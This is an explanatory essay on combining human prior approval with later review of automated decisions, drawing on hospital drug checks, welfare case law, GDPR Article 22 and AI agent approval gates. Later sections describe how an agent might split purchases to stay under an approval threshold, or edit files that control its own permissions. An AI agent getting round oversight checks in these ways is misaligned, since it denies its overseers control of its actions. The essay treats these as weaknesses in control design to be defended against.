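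No review of overrides could have saved her, even one on the same afternoon. In the loss model, an error found later costs *F* + *hD*, and here that was as large as *H*, the cost of an error that nobody ever corrects. When the two are equal, the condition for preferring approval becomes:

w < ecH

The term *q*, the share of errors that later review finds, has dropped out because even a thorough later review does not help the person harmed. Approval is worthwhile if its burden is smaller than the harm it prevents. Only someone watching the patient could have detected this error in time.

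Later review could still protect other patients. On 19 January 2018, a hospital group began examining which paralysing drugs staff could take by override, and it decided to remove vecuronium from the list. Outsiders learned of the error much more slowly. WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say* reports that a Vanderbilt doctor appears to have told the county medical examiner's office that the patient died from bleeding and that any medication error was "hearsay". A complaint brought federal inspectors to the hospital on 31 October 2018, ten months after the injection. The government threatened to end the hospital's Medicare agreement, then accepted its plan of correction on 29 November.

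*Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors*, by the patient safety organisation ECRI, points out that the inspection report leaves out how many overrides nurses made each day to keep up with their work. If overrides were routine, this one was an ordinary shortcut that went wrong, and disciplining one nurse would leave the shortcut in place. ECRI suggests that hospitals decide whether vecuronium should be available outside the operating room. Restricting the drug would protect patients even when a nurse is rushed or distracted.

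### Automatic verification and AI ranking

Hospitals can also use automatic verification, in which software approves an order by itself if the order meets conditions the hospital has set in advance. A hospital might allow this for a single ordinary dose of paracetamol if the patient is an adult with normal liver tests, no allergy to the drug and no other paracetamol on the chart. People approve the rule, but no pharmacist sees the individual order.

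American hospitals already use a similar arrangement for *standing orders*, which let nurses start certain treatments without waiting for a doctor's order. Doctors and the heads of nursing and pharmacy must approve each protocol in advance and review it regularly. Except for flu and pneumococcal vaccines, a practitioner then signs each order after the nurse has started it. Standing orders don't necessarily replace the pharmacist's check, as they do the doctor's decision, but they show that regulators accept advance approval of a rule rather than each order for some treatments.

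Automatic verification is dangerous when its conditions contain a systematic error. If the software treats an old liver test as current, it will approve every order that depends on that mistake. A similar fault occurred in early trials of the Korean system, which flags risky orders for pharmacists. Of its 667 alerts, 84 were technically wrong, partly because the system had retrieved outdated laboratory results. The researchers corrected the rules before the main tests.

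The Korean system combines more than 1,100 fixed rules, mostly about drug interactions, with a machine learning model trained on past orders that pharmacists had corrected. It flags any order that breaks a rule or that the model classifies as risky. Jeong and colleagues tested it in 2024 by having at least two pharmacists review every order for blood thinners, flagged or not.

| Hospital | Orders | Flagged by the system | Needed a pharmacist to intervene |
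|---|---|---|---|
| A, two days in March and April | 466 | 88 | 12 |
| B, five days in September | 966 | 310 | 82 |
| C, five days in September | 417 | 117 | 22 |
| C, one day in December | 31 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 1,880 | 522 | 120 |

The system flagged every order that the full review found to need intervention. If pharmacists had checked only the flagged orders, they would have had 72% fewer to review.

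The result is promising, but it does not justify approving unflagged orders automatically. Finding no errors in 1,358 unflagged orders is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.2%. At that rate, a hospital that automatically approved 100,000 of them a year could let through some 200 errors, a few of which might cause serious bleeding. The pharmacists may also have looked harder at orders they knew the system had flagged, and any error that both they and the software missed would not appear in the table.

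Ranking the orders is a more cautious use of the same software. Pharmacists still see every order but examine the riskiest ones most closely. They may then skim the unflagged orders because of automation bias. Most flags are also false alarms. At hospital A, only 12 of the 88 flagged orders needed a change. The system also collected new orders only once an hour, so a pharmacist who approved an order within two minutes, as at Vanderbilt, would usually have finished before the warning appeared.

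Software can also direct pharmacists to patients instead of orders. Abdo, Gallay and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning-based clinical predictive tool to identify patients at high risk*, developed a French system that ranks newly admitted patients by their risk of medication errors. Pharmacists then compare what the high-risk patients were taking before admission with what the hospital has prescribed. This can reveal a missing drug, such as a heart medicine that nobody remembered to continue, for which a pharmacist who checks only incoming orders would have no order to review.

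### Why is this check hard to copy?

The pharmacist's check follows three rules: approval is the default, the hospital defines the exceptions in advance, and someone reviews at least some of those exceptions afterwards. An agency that stops benefits could adopt the same rules and still get much worse results, because it lacks several things that make the check work in hospitals.

Pharmacists are trained to check medication orders and know drugs in a way that many prescribers do not. They can also compare an order with allergy records and blood tests. The examiners in Michigan, by contrast, applied the same rules as the software to much the same information. Pharmacists work for the hospital, so they are not fully independent, but they have little to gain from approving a bad order, whereas the companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot earn money when they refuse to pay.

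The speed of the check also matters. The approval at Vanderbilt took two minutes, and a pharmacist with a question can usually call the doctor, whereas an official who doubts a report of someone's earnings may have to wait weeks for an employer to reply.

Pharmacists also know many of the danger signs in advance. Researchers have established maximum doses and dangerous drug combinations over decades, and hospitals can write these as rules. Officials would have had no comparable reference for the dangers of income averaging.

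The lesson about overrides is easier to apply to automated decisions. An organisation should limit what an emergency exception allows, because people will use it when there is no emergency. At Vanderbilt, an exception meant to save time also gave access to a drug that nobody had ordered. A company that lets an AI agent restart a failed server without approval can avoid the same mistake by ensuring that the permission does not also let the agent delete data.

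## When does the law require a check before a decision takes effect?

American hospitals check drug orders in advance largely because inspectors treat it as good practice. When an agency stops a benefit or a lender refuses a loan, more specific laws may determine whether anyone has to check the decision first. American constitutional law mainly protects people's chance to respond before they lose something, while the test under European data protection law is whether a person took part in the decision, so an agency can meet one requirement and fail the other.

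### Goldberg v. Kelly

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case, New York City residents challenged how officials stopped their welfare payments. The city already had a form of prior approval. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility discussed it with them and could then recommend stopping the payments. A supervisor had to agree, and the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. Recipients could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official upheld the decision, payments stopped at once, and a full hearing was available only afterwards.

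The Court held that constitutional due process required a hearing before welfare benefits were stopped. Someone who loses welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal, and having to find money for food and rent makes the appeal harder to pursue. Many recipients could not write an effective statement, and the Court did not trust the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them to present their side. The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to be allowed to speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding had to be someone who had not taken part in the original decision. Approval by several officials was not enough, because the one with the final say never heard from the recipient in person.

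The city had argued that later hearings were cheaper, since most people accept the decision and never ask for one. The Court conceded that earlier hearings would cost more and that the city probably could not recover money paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but it gave more weight to the recipients' need. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible, and he predicted that agencies would respond by investigating new applicants for longer before paying them anything. If he was right, protecting current recipients would delay aid to other people in need.

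### Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years later the Court allowed disability benefits to be stopped before a hearing. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatrist, told him it thought he had recovered, and invited him to send more evidence. He disagreed in writing, but the agency confirmed its decision, the federal government accepted it, and his benefits stopped. He could get a hearing only after that, and people in his position waited more than a year for a decision.

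Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that courts should weigh three factors when deciding how much procedure due process requires.

| Factor | Welfare in *Goldberg* | Disability benefits in *Mathews* |
|---|---|---|
| The private interest | Money to live on, paid only to people in need | Income for disabled workers, whatever their other means |
| The risk of error, and how much further procedure would reduce it | Disputed facts, often about whether someone was telling the truth | Mostly medical findings, which doctors can explain in writing |
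| The public interest, including cost | Hearings, and payments to ineligible people in the meantime | The same |

The first factor was more evenly balanced than the table shows. Half of disabled workers' families had less than $940 in cash and other liquid assets, according to 1965 figures cited in the case. Powell thought they could turn to other support, such as food stamps. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession after his benefits stopped.

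Mathews v. Eldridge gives little support for using software to stop payments before recipients are told why. Eldridge had received reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to answer before he lost any money. The Court decided only that he did not also need a hearing before his payments stopped. Michigan's claimants won the 2019 ruling partly because they alleged that the agency had not given them adequate notice.

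### How a systematic error changes the second factor

Both sides in *Mathews* argued about error rates. Groups supporting Eldridge pointed out that claimants won 58.6% of their appeals against reconsideration decisions, the agency's own second look at a case. Powell replied that the rate should be calculated from all denials of benefits, of which claimants had overturned 12.2%. About three-quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, which typically took two months. Without the reversals at reconsideration, the rate was 3.3%. As with insurers' overturn rates, none of these figures measures how many decisions were wrong.

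Powell also wrote that due process rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". One faulty rule in a computer system can make errors common. Suppose a state uses software to stop 10,000 people's benefits a year, and hearings beforehand cost $300 each and catch half of the errors. If 3% of the decisions are wrong, hearings for everyone would cost $3 million and prevent 150 wrongful cutoffs, or $20,000 for each one prevented. If a faulty rule makes 40% of the decisions wrong, the same hearings would prevent 2,000 wrongful cutoffs, at $1,500 each.

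The calculation assumes that the hearing officer can reject the faulty rule, which the examiners in Michigan could not do. The second factor covers the risk of error and the value of additional or substitute safeguards, so a high error rate does not automatically favour hearings. A court could reasonably conclude that the state should instead test its software against real weekly wages, or show claimants the figures for each week and ask whether they are right.

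An average error rate can also hide a systematic error. If the software wrongly decides every case involving irregular pay, and those cases account for all 300 errors in the 3% example, the error rate is 3% across the programme but 100% for people with irregular pay. Powell's test does not specify which group a court should use to measure the error rate.

The other two factors apply to an automated cut much as they do to any other. The private interest depends on what the benefit is for, and a cut to means-tested support is closer to *Goldberg*. The state can object to the cost of hearings, but software can send each person the reasons in advance at little cost, so expense is a weak reason for giving no notice at all.

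### Suspensive effect

An appeal that suspends the decision can satisfy *Goldberg*. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a state that keeps paying benefits until the full hearing does not need to hold an earlier one. Congress later gave disability claimants a similar protection that the Constitution had not required. People whose benefits are stopped on medical grounds can keep receiving them until the hearing decision if they ask within 10 days of receiving the notice, but they may have to repay the money if they lose.

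In Germany, an objection or lawsuit against an official decision normally suspends it, with exceptions for taxes, urgent police orders and cases in which the authority justifies immediate enforcement. Basic income support for job seekers is another exception. If the job centre stops the payments, an objection does not restart them, and the claimant has to ask a court for temporary help. However, an objection does normally suspend a demand to repay past benefits.

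The Netherlands has the opposite rule, so an authority can generally act on a decision while it is still being disputed, as happened to parents in the childcare benefits scandal. A person who cannot wait can ask a judge for an interim order, but has to show urgency. The affected person therefore has to justify a delay, whereas in Germany the authority usually has to justify acting before the dispute is over.

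### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or stopping a benefit would normally qualify. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has invoked the right.

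Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a significant decision: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The organisation can therefore refuse a loan automatically and have a person review the refusal only if the applicant later asks.

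Some national laws allow automation only in narrow circumstances. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and an official would have no discretion. Under a similar rule, Australia could not have automated the payment cancellations after Parliament changed "must" to "may".

### What counts as meaningful involvement?

Under guidance from European regulators, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign every decision. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. The Court of Justice closed a related gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

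The EDPS's 2025 report defines human oversight as meaningful when it actively improves the quality of decisions, rather than being a formality. It suggests that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume the process is automated. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but observers found that the scores guided them. The report does not offer a legal interpretation, so a process that does not meet its definition may still be lawful.

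The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in 2026, provides questions for EU institutions assessing their own systems. Its questions include whether the job description says that staff may override the system, whether they can halt it entirely without fear of reprisal, and whether each shift has a maximum workload. For decisions with legal effects, it suggests that more than one person should check independently and that the organisation should record how often they disagree. It also recommends sampling logs of both favourable and adverse decisions.

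By these standards, Cigna's reported batch signatures and the Michigan examiners' rule-bound findings would look like automated decisions, although the checklist is not a test of legal compliance. The EDPS also says an organisation should not start using software that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm until it has dealt with the risks.

### Has the digital omnibus changed Article 22?

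Article 22 has not changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending EU digital law through a package known as the digital omnibus. The proposal would have described automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions, instead of as something people have a right to avoid. It would also have relaxed the contract exception. At present, a lender whose staff could assess applications may struggle to show that automation is "necessary". Under the proposal, automation could have counted as necessary even if a person could have made the decision.

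The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. Member states also had doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the Article 22 changes from an early compromise text. But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May draft, appears to bring back part of the change. Its explanatory text restores the language of a right but keeps the looser reading of "necessary".

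The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. The existing article applies until the institutions adopt a final text.

### Newer rules in Britain, the EU and North America

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, so a fully automated decision on a disability benefit, unlike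 one on a loan, would usually need explicit consent or specific legal authority. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations using these systems to assign human oversight to trained staff with enough authority. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

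*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points out that regulators can check whether an organisation has assigned and trained someone, but cannot easily see whether that person can catch a mistake. In a study Bauer cites, 40 clinicians read knee scans with AI assistance, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of their errors.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Bauer, an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. It is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it before December 2027.

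The AI Act and the GDPR can overlap. Nannini and colleagues note that an AI agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk under the AI Act and may also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. Until the AI Act's duties begin, the GDPR gives a rejected applicant stronger protection.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. Level I effects are usually brief and reversible, while Level IV effects are irreversible. Software may make the final decision at Levels I and II, but a person must make it at Levels III and IV. This follows the same reasoning as the loss model, in which prior approval is worth more when later correction can repair less of the harm. The directive's weakness is that agencies score their own systems, and safeguards elsewhere in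 a project can lower the score enough to move a borderline system below Level III.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets a health insurer use software to approve care, but only a licensed clinician may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The clinician must consider the patient's history and circumstances. Texas now bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each one individually. Under these laws, denials must wait for human review, while approvals can take effect at once. The laws do not set a minimum time for reading a file, so a clinician could still approve denials too quickly. They also generally do not apply to the employer-funded plans that ERISA protects from state insurance law.

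| Rule | Human role before the decision takes effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Required for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Not required for most decisions; people can ask for it | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Someone must be able to override the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
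| Canada's directive | A person decides at Levels III and IV | In force for federal agencies |
| California's SB 1120 | A clinician decides medical necessity denials | In force |

### Should people have to ask for a human?

The British government argued that the old rule was unclear and discouraged useful automation. Supporters of its approach can also argue that a general ban encourages token approval, because an employee's signature may be enough to keep a process outside Article 22 until a regulator investigates. Review on request focuses staff time on disputed cases, and the person who requests it can show the reviewer where the mistake is.

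Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. Approvers who spend five minutes on each decision would need about 830 hours. If they approve almost everything and catch only 10% of the errors, they prevent 50 wrong decisions. If instead 12% of the people wronged ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, they fix 48 wrong decisions with far less work.

But if careful approvers catch half of the errors, they prevent 250. Retrospective review would match that only if more than 60% of the people wronged asked for it. Appeal rates for American insurance denials are far lower, though people might use a simpler process more often. Opponents of the British approach can therefore accept that token approval is useless and still prefer a law that requires real involvement, provided regulators enforce it.

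Unlike the group of 50, the group of 48 also has to live with the wrong decision until a review succeeds. The British law requires organisations to let people obtain human intervention, but it does not generally suspend the decision in the meantime. Someone refused a loan may be able to borrow elsewhere. But someone whose income has stopped, which was the Court's concern in *Goldberg*, may already have missed a rent payment by the time a person looks at the case.

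## How can approval and later review be combined?

An organisation can use both prior approval and later review on the same system. For example, a person might approve every refusal before it takes effect, while auditors later examine a random sample of refusals and grants. Approvers can then spend their time on the mistakes that are hardest to repair. However, adding a second check can change how carefully people carry out the first.

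### Software may grant, but only a person may refuse

Under one arrangement, software can grant an application but must send any case it would refuse to a person. Most eligible applicants still get a quick answer. Several American states have adopted a version of this rule for health insurers. It takes less staff time than having a person review every application. If the software would refuse 2,000 of 10,000 applications and each takes 15 minutes to examine, staff need 500 hours instead of 2,500.

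In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes the same rule for humanitarian aid. The software ranks households and builds a queue for a person to review, but it is not allowed to reject anyone. Nowak has so far trained the software only on a synthetic population.

The rule offers less protection when the budget is fixed. If an agency can help 1,000 households and the software ranks a family 5,000th, the family gets nothing even though nobody has rejected it. Each wrongful grant also takes the place of a grant to someone eligible. Nowak cites a cash programme in Togo that used phone data to find the poorest households. In a rural evaluation, 53% of the households it selected were outside the target group, and it missed 53% of the households in that group.

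Requiring a person's approval only for refusals also gives managers a reason to make the software more lenient. Suppose they halve the 500 hours of work by letting the software grant 1,000 of the 2,000 doubtful applications. If 600 of those applicants are ineligible and each receives £500, the agency saves 250 hours and wrongly pays out £300,000. That could still be reasonable if the other 400 families badly needed the money, but the agency should know how much it is paying out wrongly.

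Complaints would rarely reveal the problem, but a random audit of grants would. If the 600 wrongful payments are the only errors among 9,000 grants, a sample of 300 grants would include about 20 of them. An audit of refusals alone would find none. The EDPS gives 10% of decisions as an example of a sampling rate, but checking a fixed number from each group can take less time. Checking 300 grants and 300 refusals at 15 minutes each takes 150 hours.

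For some decisions, a person should approve doubtful grants, rather than refusals, before they take effect. For example, wrongly granting a driving licence to someone with poor eyesight endangers other people.

### Approval only for steps that are hard to undo

Developers of AI agents often reserve approval for the riskiest actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage version that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The system sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do.

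*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for when an agent should ask:

ask if *p* < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated chance of success, τ is the lowest acceptable chance, and *B* is the agent's spending limit. With τ at 90% and *B* at £200, an agent that is 95% confident could make a refundable £150 hotel booking on its own but would have to ask before making a £250 one.

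*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientists. Its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before changing files elsewhere in the user's home directory or submitting a set of computing jobs. The first restriction exists because some of those files control the agents' own permissions. An easily undone edit to one of them could remove the approval requirement for a later action that is hard to undo.

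Requiring prior approval only for irreversible actions, and reviewing the rest later, could keep the number of approvals very low. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement. These figures are approximate because Anthropic's own model classified the actions from limited context.

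The same study found that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, supervise it differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to be monitoring the agent and interrupting it when needed instead of approving each action, but the figures don't show whether they catch more mistakes that way.

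### What happens if nobody responds?

A waiting period and a provisional action both use time limits, but they put the burden of responding on different people.

| Arrangement | At first | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period with notice | Nothing changes | The decision takes effect |
| Approval request with a time limit | Nothing changes | The action ends or stays on hold |
| Provisional action | The action takes effect | The action lapses |
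| Ordinary decision with a right of appeal | The decision takes effect | The decision stands |

HMRC's month of notice before suspending child benefit is a waiting period, so it protects only families who reply. An agency could also protect people who don't reply by having someone examine their files before payments stop. The reviewer could try another address or telephone number, which might have helped Michigan claimants whose notices went to old addresses.

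*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a system that requests approval for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account. If the approver doesn't answer in time, the system cancels the action or keeps it on hold. This is safe for the account holder, but it could let a fraudster withdraw money in the meantime.

With a provisional action, a bank could block an account at once for 24 hours and let the block lapse unless an employee confirms it. The customer does not have to appeal, because the bank must act to keep the block in place. However, an innocent customer may miss a payment during those 24 hours, and a justified block ends if staff are too busy to confirm it. Staff could also confirm every block without checking it, which would make their approval nominal.

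### How many errors get past both checks?

If an approver catches a share *c* of errors and later review finds a share *q* of the rest, the share that nobody ever corrects is:

(1 − c)(1 − q)

If *c* is 50% and *q* is 10%, the result is 45%. Of 500 wrong decisions, the approver stops 250 and later review finds 25, which leaves 225.

This calculation works only if *q* describes the errors the approver missed. An organisation that measured *q* before it introduced approval will probably be too optimistic, because a later reviewer will often miss the same errors as the approver, especially when both rely on the same data or premise.

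Suppose half of the 500 errors come from a faulty rule that both the approver and the later reviewer accept, and the other half are one-off mistakes. The approver catches 10% of the rule errors and 90% of the one-off mistakes, which is still 50% overall. The later reviewer can find 20% of the one-off mistakes but none of the rule errors, which is still 10% overall.

| | Faulty rule | One-off mistakes | Total |
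|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Stopped by the approver | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Found by later review | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Never corrected | 225 | 20 | 245 |

Later review now corrects five decisions instead of 25, and 49% of the errors remain. Spending more on the same kind of review barely helps. If the later reviewer found 80% of one-off mistakes, which is 40% of all errors, the simple formula would give 150 remaining errors, but the actual number would be 230.

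Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a general version of this calculation for AI models that write and check software. Applied to two reviewers, it becomes:

share missed by both = (average miss rate of the first × average miss rate of the second) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tend to miss the same errors. In the example it is 4 percentage points, the difference between 45% and 49%.

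Two checks can miss the same errors even when separate organisations run them. An outside reviewer, such as the one who automatically receives upheld Medicare Advantage denials, has no stake in the insurer's decision but may work from the same incomplete file. Using another AI model for the second check may not solve the problem either. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment in which combining five AI-written programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. A second check adds most when it uses different evidence, such as weekly payslips instead of the quarterly total that the software averaged.

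### Does a second check make people careless?

People may also try less hard when they know someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* by having people search simulated breast scans for the letter E. In the first experiment, where partners could not see each other's results, people working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% that two independent searchers would find.

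In the second experiment, the second checkers saw marks that they believed a partner had made, but Cymek had scripted the marks to make the partner look highly reliable. Second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first checkers and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter of the test, the scripted partner missed every target. The second checkers found 34% of these targets, about the same as people working alone (36%). Seeing earlier results made second checkers quicker than first checkers, but their check was still useful.

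*Redundant Automation Monitoring* found a larger problem in a task closer to overseeing automated decisions. People who shared the job of monitoring an automated system cross-checked it less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so two people did no better than one. When they expected feedback on their individual performance, this loss disappeared and pairs did better than one person. An organisation that uses two checkers should therefore record what each one finds.

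Double checks in hospitals are often less independent than intended. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses carried out more than 90% of required double checks in one set of observations, but only about 1% were fully independent. When the first nurse's information influenced the second, the extra check did not significantly reduce errors. In the children's wards observed for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, the second check was "performative at best", partly because there were too few staff.

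A systematic review described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking drugs prevents more errors than single-checking. Most of the studies did not establish whether staff had checked independently, so the review doesn't show that independent checks fail.

In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, the odds of reporting frequent errors were six times as high in units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation as in units that double-checked every drug. Checking only the riskiest cases could make staff careless about the rest, but that is a doubtful explanation here, because units with no double check did not report significantly more errors than units that checked every drug. Some units may instead have introduced selective checks because they already had many errors.

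Approvers can become less careful even without a second checker. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing code from AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The researchers thought that even if reviewers had learned the code was reliable, this would not justify so large a drop in effort. A catch rate measured in an approver's first month may therefore overstate the share of errors they catch a year later.

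Sending approvers more cases can also reduce the number of errors they stop. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a longer queue leads reviewers to let more work through unchecked and to spend less effort on the rest. Suppose approvers receive 400 cases containing 20 errors and catch half of the errors. If they receive 1,000 cases containing 30 errors and catch only 30% of the errors, they stop nine instead of ten.

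### Keeping an agent working while it waits

In *Sema Code* (2026), an AI coding agent that needs permission pauses until the user answers. This is simple, but one unanswered request can hold up a whole task. Nannini and colleagues worry that such bottlenecks lead organisations to cut back on oversight, so they want systems to hold only the steps that depend on the unapproved action.

Suppose an agent is organising an office move and needs approval to hire a removal company. While it waits, it can list the furniture, but it cannot book the lift until it has the company's arrival time. It already has a moving date to email to staff, so a system that traces only the flow of data would let it send the email. The date may change if the manager rejects the company, so the system should also hold steps that would be wrong if approval were refused.

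Circumstances may change before someone approves an action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the full details of an action awaiting approval and runs exactly that version afterwards, so the agent cannot alter it. In *Faramesh* (2026), approval instead triggers a new check against the current rules and circumstances. The two methods solve different problems, and an organisation can use both. If an agent proposes a £400 order at nine and a manager approves it at three, the saved version keeps the price at £400, and the new check can reveal that a colleague has already bought the item.

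### When there is no time to ask

People cannot approve each action when a competent reviewer would need more time than is available. For these cases, Ghanem proposes that an accountable person set limits in advance. The software may take reversible actions within those limits, and staff audit a sample of them afterwards. Outside the limits, the software must wait for approval or cannot act at all. Similarly, hospitals decide in advance which drugs nurses may take from storage in an emergency.

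Suppose attackers are trying 1,000 stolen passwords a minute on a shop's website. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to approve a response, the attackers can try 20,000 passwords in that time. The shop could let its software block suspicious internet addresses for an hour, with no more than 500 blocked at a time. The one-hour limit reduces the harm to a customer blocked by mistake, and the cap stops a faulty rule from locking out everyone.

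A drawback of Ghanem's proposal is that someone has to predict which actions will be safe. The proposal is conceptual, and no experiment has yet compared it with approving each action.

### Splitting one action into several

People and agents can get around a threshold by dividing an action into smaller ones. If an agent must ask before spending more than £1,000, it can place three orders of £800 without asking. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, for example by trying smaller orders after the system blocks a large one. A limit on total spending per day or per supplier would catch this. If the agent delegates work to other agents, they should all share one limit. Otherwise, five agents with £1,000 each could spend £5,000 without asking.

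Reversibility has the same weakness. If a company keeps three copies of a database, deleting the first or second is reversible because another copy remains, but deleting the third destroys the data. A system that checks each deletion without counting the remaining copies could allow all three. Anthropic's 0.8% figure has a related limitation, because the researchers examined actions one at a time and could not see the actions' combined effects.

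Tighter rules also have drawbacks. A daily limit will sometimes block several unrelated, harmless purchases, and every extra prompt adds to the approver's workload.

### What should an organisation measure?

An organisation needs at least four measures to know whether its arrangement works.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Re-examine a random sample of grants and refusals | Errors that the auditors also fail to recognise |
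| Catch rate | Give approvers planted wrong cases that cannot take effect | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Appeal rate by group | Divide appeals by adverse decisions for each group | Whether people accept a decision or cannot challenge it |
| Days to correction | Count from the decision's effect to full correction | Errors that nobody has found |

Cymek notes that airport security systems already insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans, which helps screeners detect real threats by making them less used to finding nothing. The EDPS recommends recording how accurately and quickly operators respond to such tests.

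The organisation should report catch rates separately for each kind of error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulated drug round with planted errors and hazards. They dealt correctly with a median of six of the eight, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy. Even separate rates cover only the errors that testers know to plant. An agency that believes wage averaging is accurate, for example, will not plant a case in which averaging gives the wrong answer.

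Appeal rates are more informative when compared with error rates from random samples. If 5% of refusals are wrong in each of two groups, but one group appeals 8% of refusals and the other 1%, the second group probably finds it harder to appeal. The agency could then audit more of that group's refusals or contact people directly.

The average time to correction covers only corrected errors, so an average of ten days may describe 50 errors while another 450 remain undiscovered. Auditors can reduce this distortion by recording how long each error in their random sample has already lasted. They should also report the slowest cases, since an eviction is more likely after three months without income than after ten days.
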